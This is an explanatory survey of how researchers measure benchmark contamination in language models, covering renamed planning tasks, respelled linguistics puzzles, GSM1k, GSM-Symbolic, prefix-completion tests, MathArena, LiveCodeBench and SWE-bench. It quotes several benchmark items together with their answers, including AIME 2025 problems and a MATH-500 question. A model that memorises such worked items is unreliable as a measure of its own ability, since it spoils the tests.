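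Language models read the names as words, and early models did very badly when the familiar names were replaced. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 plain problems, one with the misleading words and none with the random strings. Worked examples helped a little, and one that tracked the state after every action raised the score on the misleading version to 54. The researchers also gave 50 people one plain problem each, and 39 of them found a valid plan. They didn't test people on the disguised version, so the study doesn't show how much harder it is for humans.

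In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested it within a week. (LRM is their abbreviation for "large reasoning model".) The table gives the number of problems out of 600 that each model solved without a worked example:

| Model | Plain words | Misleading words | Random strings |
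|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | not reported |
| o1-preview | 587 (97.8%) | 317 (52.8%) | 224 (37.3%) |

The researchers made a new set of random strings in case the published replacement names were in the training data. But they also switched the prompt from English to PDDL, the formal language that planners use. GPT-4 had solved only about half as many problems with the original names in PDDL as in English (106 against 210), so the change of format may have contributed as much as the new names to the fall from 52.8% to 37.3%.

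o1-preview was not yet a reliable planner even with the usual words. On 110 plain Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, which needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%. When the researchers gave it 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 of them as unsolvable and produced a full but necessarily wrong plan for 54.

### New tasks from the planning competition

Later models have done much better. The most thorough evidence is in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which uses 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The domains include Blocksworld, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto marked squares), Miconic (running a lift) and Childsnack (making sandwiches and serving them to children, some of whom have allergies). Many of the tasks are far bigger than PlanBench's.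 The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

Each model got one attempt per task. It received the problem in PDDL and example plans from two other domains, and it could not use tools such as a planner. The validator VAL checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners, two of which had won tracks of the 2023 competition, and gave each planner 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. They then repeated the test with every action, object and relation name replaced by a random string.

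| Solver | Solved with original names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's strongest model at the time, solved more of the original tasks than any planner and came within three tasks of the best planner after renaming. Its lead came from certain domains. It solved 44 Childsnack tasks, compared with 23 for the planner Scorpion Maidu, but in Rovers, which is about coordinating vehicles on another planet, it solved only 16 to Scorpion Maidu's 31. It also used far more computing power than the planners, which run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds.

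Google's models show their reasoning, so the researchers could see whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had noticed what was behind the random names. In four domains it regularly had. It identified Sokoban, for instance, from the grid and the rules for pushing. In the other four it never named the domain. If the model had relied on recognising a familiar domain, it should have lost more tasks where recognition failed. But adding up the results by domain gives the same loss in both groups:

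| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | 104 | 97 |
| Not recognised: Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner | 141 | 134 |

These differences are small and partly due to chance. In Transport, the model solved four more tasks with random names than with the real ones, and Gemini 3 Pro did the same in Blocksworld. The written reasoning may also leave out things that influenced the answer, so the model could have drawn on a familiar domain without naming it. Still, it solved 134 of 180 tasks in domains it gave no sign of recognising, which would be very hard to do by recalling old plans.

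A model that recognises a task as Blocksworld still has to produce a plan for that particular arrangement of blocks, but recognising the domain gives it a method. Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the easy method of taking all the towers apart and rebuilding them. Because of this method exposure, a correct plan for several hundred blocks mainly shows that the model can carry out a long procedure accurately.

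### What a drop after renaming can mean

The drops in Corrêa and colleagues' study are unlikely to come from memorised answers, because the tasks were new and no answers to them had been published. Memorisation is harder to rule out for PlanBench, whose problems had been public for about two years when o1-preview came out. Small Blocksworld problems are also never very new, because there are so few of them. Three blocks can form only 13 arrangements, which gives 156 pairs of a starting arrangement and a different final one. A program that generates "new" three-block problems will soon repeat itself, and most of them may have been in a model's training data. Ten blocks can form almost 59 million arrangements.

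A better way to find out whether a model remembers answers is to compare published problems with new ones of the same size, using the same words for both. Comparing two sets of names on the same new problems shows how much the words matter instead. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 300 four-block problems, both in plain form and with 15 sets of substitute names. The model solved 96% of the plain problems, but between 5% and 47% of the renamed ones, depending on the names. Memorised plans for the plain version can't explain this range, because the underlying problems were identical.

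The model did worst when the new words made sense together in some other way, such as "plant" and "harvest" or a set of terms from court proceedings. It did better with unrelated words. This suggests that part of the drop occurs because the usual meaning of a word like "harvest" interferes with its meaning in the problem. Adding random noise to the early stages of the model's processing improved its accuracy, perhaps because this weakened the words' usual meanings.

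Given the random strings, by contrast, QwQ-32B recognised Blocksworld outright and translated the strings back into the usual actions. It finished after reasoning for about 2,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), instead of 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues take this as a sign that some version of Mystery Blocksworld was in the model's training data. So a disguise can leak into training data just as a test item can, and a good score on a well-known disguise is weaker evidence of reasoning than it was when the disguise was new.

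Some of the drop may occur because the new names are harder to read. Language models split rare words into pieces, so a random string can reach them as a series of single letters. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) describes logic problems in which ChatGPT did worse when the names of relations were garbled strings than when they were short labels such as "r1", although neither kind of name means anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more reasoning on the renamed planning tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of the problems on which it ran out of space.

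Reading difficulty doesn't account for the collapse of the early models, though. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the full list of translations from Mystery Blocksworld back to ordinary words. GPT-4 could translate well and solve 35% of the plain problems, so it should have come close to that score by translating each problem first, but it solved only 10%. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that a language model trained specifically on planning problems produced no valid plans for renamed Blocksworld. It tended to ignore the new description and go back to the original Blocksworld actions.

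Results like these support the view of Kambhampati and his colleagues that standard language models work by "approximate retrieval", which means assembling text that resembles what they have seen. This fits GPT-4, which could produce plausible plans when the words were familiar but couldn't apply the same rules under other names. The group did not extend this view to o1-preview, which they described as an "approximate reasoner". GPT-4.1, a later standard model, solved none of Corrêa and colleagues' renamed tasks, which is consistent with the group's claim that such models can't plan reliably.

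But retrieval can't be the main explanation for the best results since then. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by only 6% after renaming, while GPT-5's fell by 26% and DeepSeek-R1's by 41%, and all three found valid plans for problems that nobody had posed before. Kharlapenko and colleagues found some direct evidence of how a model can solve renamed problems. As QwQ-32B reasoned, its internal representations of different words for the same action gradually became more alike. When the researchers copied these later representations into an earlier stage of the reasoning, accuracy rose by up to ten percentage points for some sets of names, though by less on average. The model seems to work out, at least in part, what "attack" means in the problem and then use that meaning.

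Familiar words still help, and progress among smaller models has been uneven. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 planning questions. Larger models with more time to reason were better at judging whether an action is possible and what it does, which is what a validator checks at each step. They were hardly any better at judging whether a given state can be reached, which may require looking many steps ahead.

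### Linguistics puzzles with the spelling changed

Researchers have used the same technique on puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Each puzzle gives some words or sentences in an unfamiliar language along with translations, and contestants work out the rules and translate new examples. A language model may already have been trained on the language, so for *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the spelling in 82 puzzles, making up to six new versions of each.

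The researchers couldn't swap letters at random, because some of the language rules in the puzzles depend on particular letters. In Turkish, the suffix meaning "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. A new spelling can exchange one of these pairs of vowels for another, but splitting a pair may make the pattern impossible to find. The researchers wrote separate respelling rules for each puzzle, and two International Linguistics Olympiad medallists checked a sample of the respelled puzzles and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved them.

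The best models' scores fell from about 0.59 on the original puzzles to 0.48 on the respelled ones, partly because the models knew some of the languages. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still got 7% of the harder-to-guess questions right in the original spelling, compared with 1% after respelling. For example, it could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without any of the clues. The drop also appeared on puzzles from the 2025 competition that were unpublished at the time, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation either.

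Khouja and colleagues also tested people, a comparison that is missing for Mystery Blocksworld. They randomly gave 172 people either an original or a respelled puzzle, and those with respelled puzzles scored 5.7% lower. So respelling makes the puzzles somewhat harder to read, even for people who don't know the language. But the researchers used only six of the easier puzzles, and the drop in scores could be different on the hard ones, where the models also had the most trouble.

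## Mathematics problems with a single number as the answer

A validator can check a plan by running its steps, but the final answer to a competition mathematics problem is a single number, such as "204", with no steps to run. A grader must either look up the correct answer in a key or solve the problem. The keys for past public competitions are usually online.

In AI research, the best-known source of such problems is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying round for the US mathematical olympiad. There are two exams a year with 15 problems each, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, points out that this allows automatic grading by exact match. A random guess has only a one in a thousand chance of being right, but the answer key for a whole year is just 30 numbers, at most 90 digits in total.

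For a single problem, there is even less to remember. One problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems, is to find how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. It is a perfect square, for example, because it equals 4,096². In general, 2²⁴ equals (2ᵏ)ⁿ whenever k times n is 24, so n has to divide 24. The divisors greater than 1 are 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24, so the answer is 7. Someone who has seen the problem before can skip this reasoning by remembering one digit and enough of the wording to recognise the question. Someone who is only told that the answer is 7 still has to do the whole count to confirm it.

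A correct number doesn't show that the reasoning was correct. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2025) collected 200 olympiad-level problems from printed magazines, textbooks and competition materials, avoiding websites to reduce the risk of contamination. They found that models sometimes reached the right answer by guessing, without a rigorous argument.

### Writing the same test again

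One way to measure exposure is to write a second test as similar to the first as possible and keep it private. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The test set contains 1,319 of them.

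The researchers, from the training-data company Scale AI, paid people to write a matching test, GSM1k, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a similar number of steps. A second person then solved it without seeing the answer, and the company threw out problems on which the two disagreed. After a further audit and a step to match the sizes of the answers to those in GSM8K, 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems were left.

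Lower scores on GSM1k would mean little if it were harder than GSM8K, so the researchers checked this in several ways. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people who had 15 minutes for each test solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two language models that predate GSM8K's release also did about equally well on both.

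The researchers then tested more than 60 models between April and July 2024. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 |

The gaps of six to eight points are too large to be chance, since the standard error of such a difference is at most about two points. But they depend on the prompt. When the researchers changed the worked examples and the answer format, the gap for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while Math-Shepherd's stayed at about 7.

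The score formula from the first section turns these gaps into estimates of exposure. Phi-2's scores are consistent with it recalling about an eighth of the GSM8K answers and solving half of the remaining problems. The formula is less informative for GPT-4o. Memorising a fifth of the answers would have raised its score by only 1.4 points, because it could solve nearly all of those problems anyway. Its tiny gap therefore doesn't prove that it had never seen GSM8K.

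Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the small gaps of the strongest models. Their developers may have kept test questions out of the training data more carefully, or the models may be able to solve new problems even if they had trained on test questions. They lean towards the second, partly because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. It seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the training data for that model alone.

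Memorising test questions doesn't explain all of the weaker models' gaps either. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps, yet it gave the GSM8K questions a fairly low probability, which suggests that it hadn't memorised them. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and those scores may have revealed the correct chains of reasoning. Developers can also raise a score by training on similar problems, or by releasing whichever version of a model does best on GSM8K. The Llemma models, by contrast, showed hardly any gap, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

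### Changing the names and numbers

Scale AI paid its workers about $180,000 for GSM1k. A program can vary existing problems much more cheaply. In one GSM8K problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. If the program only changes James's name to Maria, a model that has memorised the answer will still be right. But if it changes the length of the letters to five pages, the answer becomes 1,040, and a model that has only memorised 624 will be wrong.

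In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates of this kind and generated 50 versions of each, making 50 tests of 100 questions. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 did better on the original questions than on the typical new test, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation, and argued more broadly that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

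The researchers also emphasized how widely each model's scores varied from set to set. The best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But scores on a 100-question test vary by chance. A model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four points on such a test, so the best and worst of 50 independent tests would typically be about 18 points apart. The 50 sets share templates, which should reduce the spread somewhat, but a range of 12 to 15 points is not evidence of unusual fragility.

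The comparison with the original questions is also imprecise, since there are only 100 of those too. Although 21 of 25 models did better on the originals, all 25 answered the same ones, and if those happened to have slightly easier numbers, nearly every model would have done better on them. The researchers tried to prevent this by keeping the new numbers close to the original range. They also reported much larger drops, of up to 65%, when they added irrelevant information to the problems, but this changes the task, so those drops measure how easily models are distracted as well as what they remember.

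Hong, Wu and colleagues applied the method to harder problems in *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, a 2026 conference paper. They wrote generators for 115 problems from MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 is drawn from, and produced five variants of each. All 33 models did worse on the variants. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 97.4% to 92.5%, DeepSeek-R1 from 100% to 92.5%, and GPT-4o from 83.5% to 76.7%. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, fell from 87.8% to 72.7%. These models date from early 2025 or before.

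Hong and colleagues adjusted the generators by hand to keep the difficulty constant, and they report no significant increase in calculation errors. Still, random numbers can make a problem less neat. One original problem has a right triangle with shorter sides of 10 and 24, so the longest side is 26. In a variant with shorter sides of 16 and 10, the longest side is the square root of 356, and the model has to round its final answer correctly to score the point.

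The score formula shows that something other than memory must have played a part. If the variants were exactly as hard as the originals, DeepSeek-R1's perfect score would mean that it had recalled every answer it couldn't work out. More plausibly, some variants were harder or a few generators had faults. In seven of the 115 cases, DeepSeek-R1 solved the original but at most one of the five variants. Other strong models had five to ten such cases. The models may have memorised the same well-known problems, but a few generators that made faulty or harder variants would produce the same pattern.

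### Completing half a problem

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used a test that doesn't depend on matching difficulty. They gave models only the beginning of a problem and had them continue it. For the problem about 2²⁴, the prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", which can't be solved because it stops before 2²⁴ appears. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same series, completed the question word for word, wrote out a solution and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, generated a different question and answered that.

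The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60%:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench came out after the models, which is why the models generally couldn't complete problems from these tests. Some endings are easy to guess when little text is missing. Given 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 17% of them exactly. But guessing can't account for its result on MATH-500, where it also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly after seeing only the first 60% of each, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen answered 2% correctly and Llama 1%.

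These results show that Qwen2.5's training data included many of the questions, and the solutions it wrote suggest that the data included worked answers too. They don't show that the model needed those answers, because a model could recall a question's missing words and then solve the problem by working through it.

A drop in a model's score after the numbers in the problems are changed does not show how much the model has memorised. In Hong and colleagues' test, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B lost 14.6 points and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 15.1. Yet Llama could complete hardly any MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, so its drop probably has more to do with harder variants and unreliable calculation than with memorisation.

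Wu and colleagues' findings were relevant to a puzzle about *reinforcement learning with a verifier*, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded when a program accepts its answer. In 2025, several research groups reported that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. The same training did little for Llama. Qwen2.5 seemed to be learning to reason from rewards that contained no information about reasoning.

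Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and also saw Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rise. Part of the rise occurred because the model did much worse on questions in its official chat format, and training mostly brought it back to the score it could already reach without that format. To test the rest of the rise, they trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and squares. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, eventually beating the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. It gained little and unreliably with random rewards, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

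They also suggest how random rewards could bring out memorised answers. The training method counteracts large changes in a token's probability, for example those of more than 20% in either direction. If the probability starts at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards move it between them without a clear direction. If it starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. The method then pushes the probability back up when it falls too far but never pushes it down, so the token becomes more likely over time. Memorised answers consist largely of such high-probability tokens.

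The arithmetic experiment is not a perfect control, because newness is not the only difference between long calculations and competition problems. Models answer the calculations in a different style, and the researchers had to give partial credit for close answers because exact ones were rare. A new set of problems like those in MATH-500 would have been a better comparison. But anyone who claims that random rewards improve reasoning now has to show it on problems the model hasn't seen, which the original MATH-500 results can't do.

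### A new exam every year

Mathematics competitions produce new problems each year without help from AI researchers. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) uses these problems to test AI models. The group, from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, ran models on each competition within a few hours or days after it ended, before developers could add the problems to training data. Each model attempted each problem four times, and its score was the average. The public results marked any model released after the competition. By autumn 2025, the group had tested over 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions.

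The researchers compared each model's scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 to see whether the older exams had leaked. They used human results to adjust for any difference in difficulty. If the top 10% of contestants scored higher in 2024 than in 2025, for example, a model at that level should have too. Many models did better on the 2024 exam than this predicted, often by 10% to 20%. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, beat the prediction by about 40%. The discrepancies were much smaller for HMMT, a less famous student competition with harder problems.

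With 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 points, so a 10-point difference for one model is weak evidence. The adjustment based on human results is also approximate, because the problems that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for models. But chance is unlikely to explain QwQ-32B-Preview's result, or why so many models deviate in the same direction on AIME and much less on HMMT.

Whether an exam is new depends on the model being tested. AIME 2025 took place on 6 and 12 February 2025, and it is still a clean test for any model whose training data ends before then. For models with later training data, the problems and answers were already public.

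The strongest models soon became too good for these competitions to test them well anyway. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME 2025 and averaged 91.3% over four competitions, though it was released after all of them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that MathArena has since retired its competition tests because of saturation and worries about contamination. MathArena's current test with short final answers, ArXivMath, adds questions from newly published research papers every month and drops them after three months. Models can use a computer but not the internet, where they could find the papers. On the October 2026 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.4%, Gemini 4 Argon 83.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 79.8% and the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro 45.7%. Models have almost always done about equally well on questions from before and after their release, so exposure to the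 questions can't explain much of these scores.

### New problems with old ideas

Some AIME 2025 problems weren't entirely new even on the day of the exam. Balunovic and colleagues used Deep Research, OpenAI's web research tool, to look for earlier versions, and found similar problems online for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and for one HMMT problem. Most were among the easier problems.

The first problem asks for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Someone had already asked on Quora, a question-and-answer site, in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 has to divide 56, so b can be 1, 7, 21 or 49. This list almost exposes the answer, because anyone who knows it only has to leave out 1 and 7, which are too small, and add 21 and 49 to get 70.

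Another AIME problem asks for the sum of all positive whole numbers n for which n + 2 divides 3(n + 3)(n² + 9). The similar problem online asks when n + 3 divides n² + 27. The AIME problem was new, so remembering the online problem's answer would not help, but the same method solves both. Replacing n by −2 gives the remainder on division by n + 2, which is 3 × 1 × 13 = 39. Since n is positive, n + 2 has to be 3, 13 or 39, which makes n equal to 1, 11 or 37, and the sum is 49. In the online problem, replacing n by −3 gives 36.

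Balunovic and colleagues criticise tests that change the numbers in existing problems because the variants need the same reasoning as the originals, whereas new competition problems call for new strategies. Their own search shows that new competition problems differ from such variants only in degree. Contestants learn standard techniques from old exams, and a model trained on those exams has learned many of the same techniques. A new AIME therefore measures how well a contestant or model can choose and combine known techniques on unfamiliar problems, but testing for new ideas requires problems that nobody has solved yet.

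The near-copies can't have made much difference to the best scores. OpenAI released o3-mini shortly before AIME 2025, and at its highest setting the model scored 86.7% on the exam, an average of 26 problems out of 30. Even if it answered all eight problems that had earlier versions from memory, it must have solved an average of 18 of the other 22.

### How much of the old scores was ability

For some models, comparing scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams gives a rough upper limit on the effect of exposure. Sun and colleagues compiled the 2024 scores in the following table, mostly from developers' reports and MathArena. The 2025 scores come from MathArena's own tests. All the models date from the first half of 2025.

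| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 87.3% | 86.7% | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 85.7% | 80.8% | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 70.0% | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.4% | 70.0% | 10.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5% | 65.8% | 13.7 |

The differences may partly reflect a somewhat harder exam in 2025, differences in how the testers ran the models, and a good deal of chance. The Qwen3 models and QwQ-32B came out after the 2025 exam, so their scores in the second column may also reflect some exposure. Those of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 do not, because both models came out before it. Exposure may account for up to about ten of DeepSeek-R1's 80 points and almost none of o3-mini's score.

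On GSM8K in 2024, exposure and other forms of tuning to the test accounted for about six of Phi-2's 57 points and seven of Math-Shepherd's 83, and almost none of the scores of GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude 3 Opus. On MATH, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept more than four-fifths of its score when the numbers in the problems were changed. It solved 73% of Hong and colleagues' variants, against 88% of the originals, even though the base version could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from memory. QwQ-32B-Preview is the clearest case of a model with a badly misleading AIME 2024 score, as it scored only 33.3% on the 2025 exam.

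But exposure to the problems can't explain the rise in scores over time. GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in May 2024, scored 11.7% on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini, released nine months later, scored 86.7% on the same problems, slightly above the level of the top 1% of human contestants. Both models came out before anyone had sat the exam.

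## Programming: contest problems and bug fixes from public code

A grader can mark an AIME answer by comparing it with one number, but two people who solve the same programming problem will rarely write the same program. Graders therefore run the program instead of reading it. A *unit test* runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result, and a solution counts as correct if it passes all its tests.

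### What unit tests miss

Suppose a function must decide whether a year is a leap year, and the tests try 2023 (no), 2024 (yes) and 2000 (yes). A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three tests, but it gives the wrong answer for 1900, which was not a leap year. A program that only stores the three answers also passes. Tests check a program on only some inputs, so they can't prove that it is right on the others.

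More tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that some scores on HumanEval, a popular set of 164 short programming problems, dropped by up to 8% when other researchers added tests. For bug fixes in real software, *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three AI systems in which an average of 7.8% of the fixes that passed their tests were wrong.

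Tests can also reject correct programs. If the leap-year tests call a function named `is_leap_year`, but the task never mentions that name, a correct function called `leap` will fail. This rarely happens with contest problems, because the problem statement specifies exactly what the program will read and what it should print. The issue is much more serious for tests that programmers wrote for their own software.

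### Contest problems before and after the cutoff

Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, publishes the contestants' solutions and the test cases after each contest. Many people also post solutions on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A language model may therefore have trained on the solution to any problem published before its training cutoff, the date its training data ends.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, used this to look for contamination in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both with a cutoff of September 2021. They cite an informal check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Their own test covered about 8,100 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and about 840 from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program.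 They asked the models for only the final number on Project Euler puzzles, and neither model solved any of the 73 published after the cutoff.

That could mean the newer puzzles were harder. To separate the two explanations, the researchers counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub and adjusted for each site's difficulty ratings. Before the cutoff, GPT-4 did better on problems that appeared more often. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the count raised its odds of success on Project Euler by 48%, enough to turn a 10% chance into about 14%. On Codeforces, the same increase raised the odds of passing a test case by only 4.5%, enough to turn 10% into 10.4%. After the cutoff, the Codeforces effect was zero, give or take about 1.4%.

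Harder problems would lower GPT-4's scores, but they wouldn't explain why it did better on problems with more GitHub copies only before the cutoff. The Codeforces result is therefore good evidence of exposure, though it doesn't show that exposure raised scores by much. Project Euler doesn't allow the same comparison because GPT-4 solved none of its problems from after the cutoff, so success couldn't vary with the number of GitHub copies.

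### LiveCodeBench and the use of release dates

Jain and colleagues built LiveCodeBench around this idea. Its first versions contained 511 contest problems from May 2023 to May 2024, nearly all from LeetCode and AtCoder, each labelled with its release date. Testers use only problems released after a model's training cutoff, or after the model's release if the developer hasn't published a cutoff.

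Some models did much worse on newer problems. One base model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, around the time the model was released. GPT-4o did worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, and its official training data cutoff was that same month.

Comparing models with different cutoffs on the same problems can show whether the later problems were just harder. Suppose model A scores 50% on problems from before its cutoff and 30% on later ones. Model B, whose cutoff came before all of these problems, scores 40% and 35% on the same two sets. If the harder problems affect both models equally, they account for 5 points of A's 20-point drop, and exposure probably accounts for the other 15.

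In LiveCodeBench, the best candidate for model B is GPT-4 Turbo, which had a training cutoff of April 2023 and had therefore seen none of the problems. Its scores didn't change drastically from month to month, and neither did those of Gemini Pro, Mistral Large or the Claude 3 models, so the LeetCode problems can't have become much harder. The DeepSeek models and GPT-4o had fairly steady scores on AtCoder, which suggests that their training data contained LeetCode solutions but few from AtCoder.

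With only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, a monthly score near 50% has a standard error of about 12 points. DeepSeek's fall from 60% to almost zero is far too large to be chance, but chance could explain a moderate drop in a single month.

Filtering problems by release date also limits how long each one is useful. To compare the DeepSeek models fairly with others, Jain and colleagues had to discard problems released before September 2023, which left 349 of the original 511. None of the 511 would be new to a model with a June 2024 cutoff, so the method works only as long as someone keeps adding problems.

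The strongest models now do extremely well on new contest problems, whose answers they can't have remembered. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that its models had solved all 12 problems at that year's world final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best human team solved 11. GPT-5 produced 11 of the solutions, and an unreleased model solved the hardest problem.

### How SWE-bench turns a bug report into a test item

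Contest problems are short and self-contained, whereas most professional programmers work on large existing programs. In 2023, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems from 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. It tests whether a model can fix real software. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how an item comes about:

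1. Someone reports a bug or requests a feature on GitHub, in a post called an *issue*.
2. A programmer submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, along with new tests. The project's maintainers accept it.
3. The benchmark's makers take the code as it was before the change. The model gets this code and the text of the issue, but not the tests.
4. They run the model's version on two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is gone. The second passes both before and after, and shows whether the model has broken anything else.

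Any change that passes both sets counts as correct, even if it looks nothing like the programmer's own fix, which researchers call the *gold patch*. In one good item, a user reported that the mathematics library SymPy crashed on the formula (2x)/(x − 1), and the new test checks that SymPy can handle the same formula.

In many other items, the tests check details of the gold patch that the issue doesn't mention. For example, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn noticed that a setting called `copy` had no effect and asked whether they were missing something. The maintainers decided to phase the setting out, and the test checks for a warning with the exact wording they had agreed on. It would be nearly impossible to pass this test from the issue alone.

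OpenAI therefore hired 93 programmers to screen 1,699 of the items, with three checking each one. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team then removed every item with a serious flaw and chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original.

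SWE-bench Verified became the standard measure of AI programming, but it covers a narrow range of work. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report that nearly half of its items come from one project, the web framework Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. The screeners estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the code could fix about 90% of the issues in under an hour. All the code, issues and fixes were public long before the benchmark existed.

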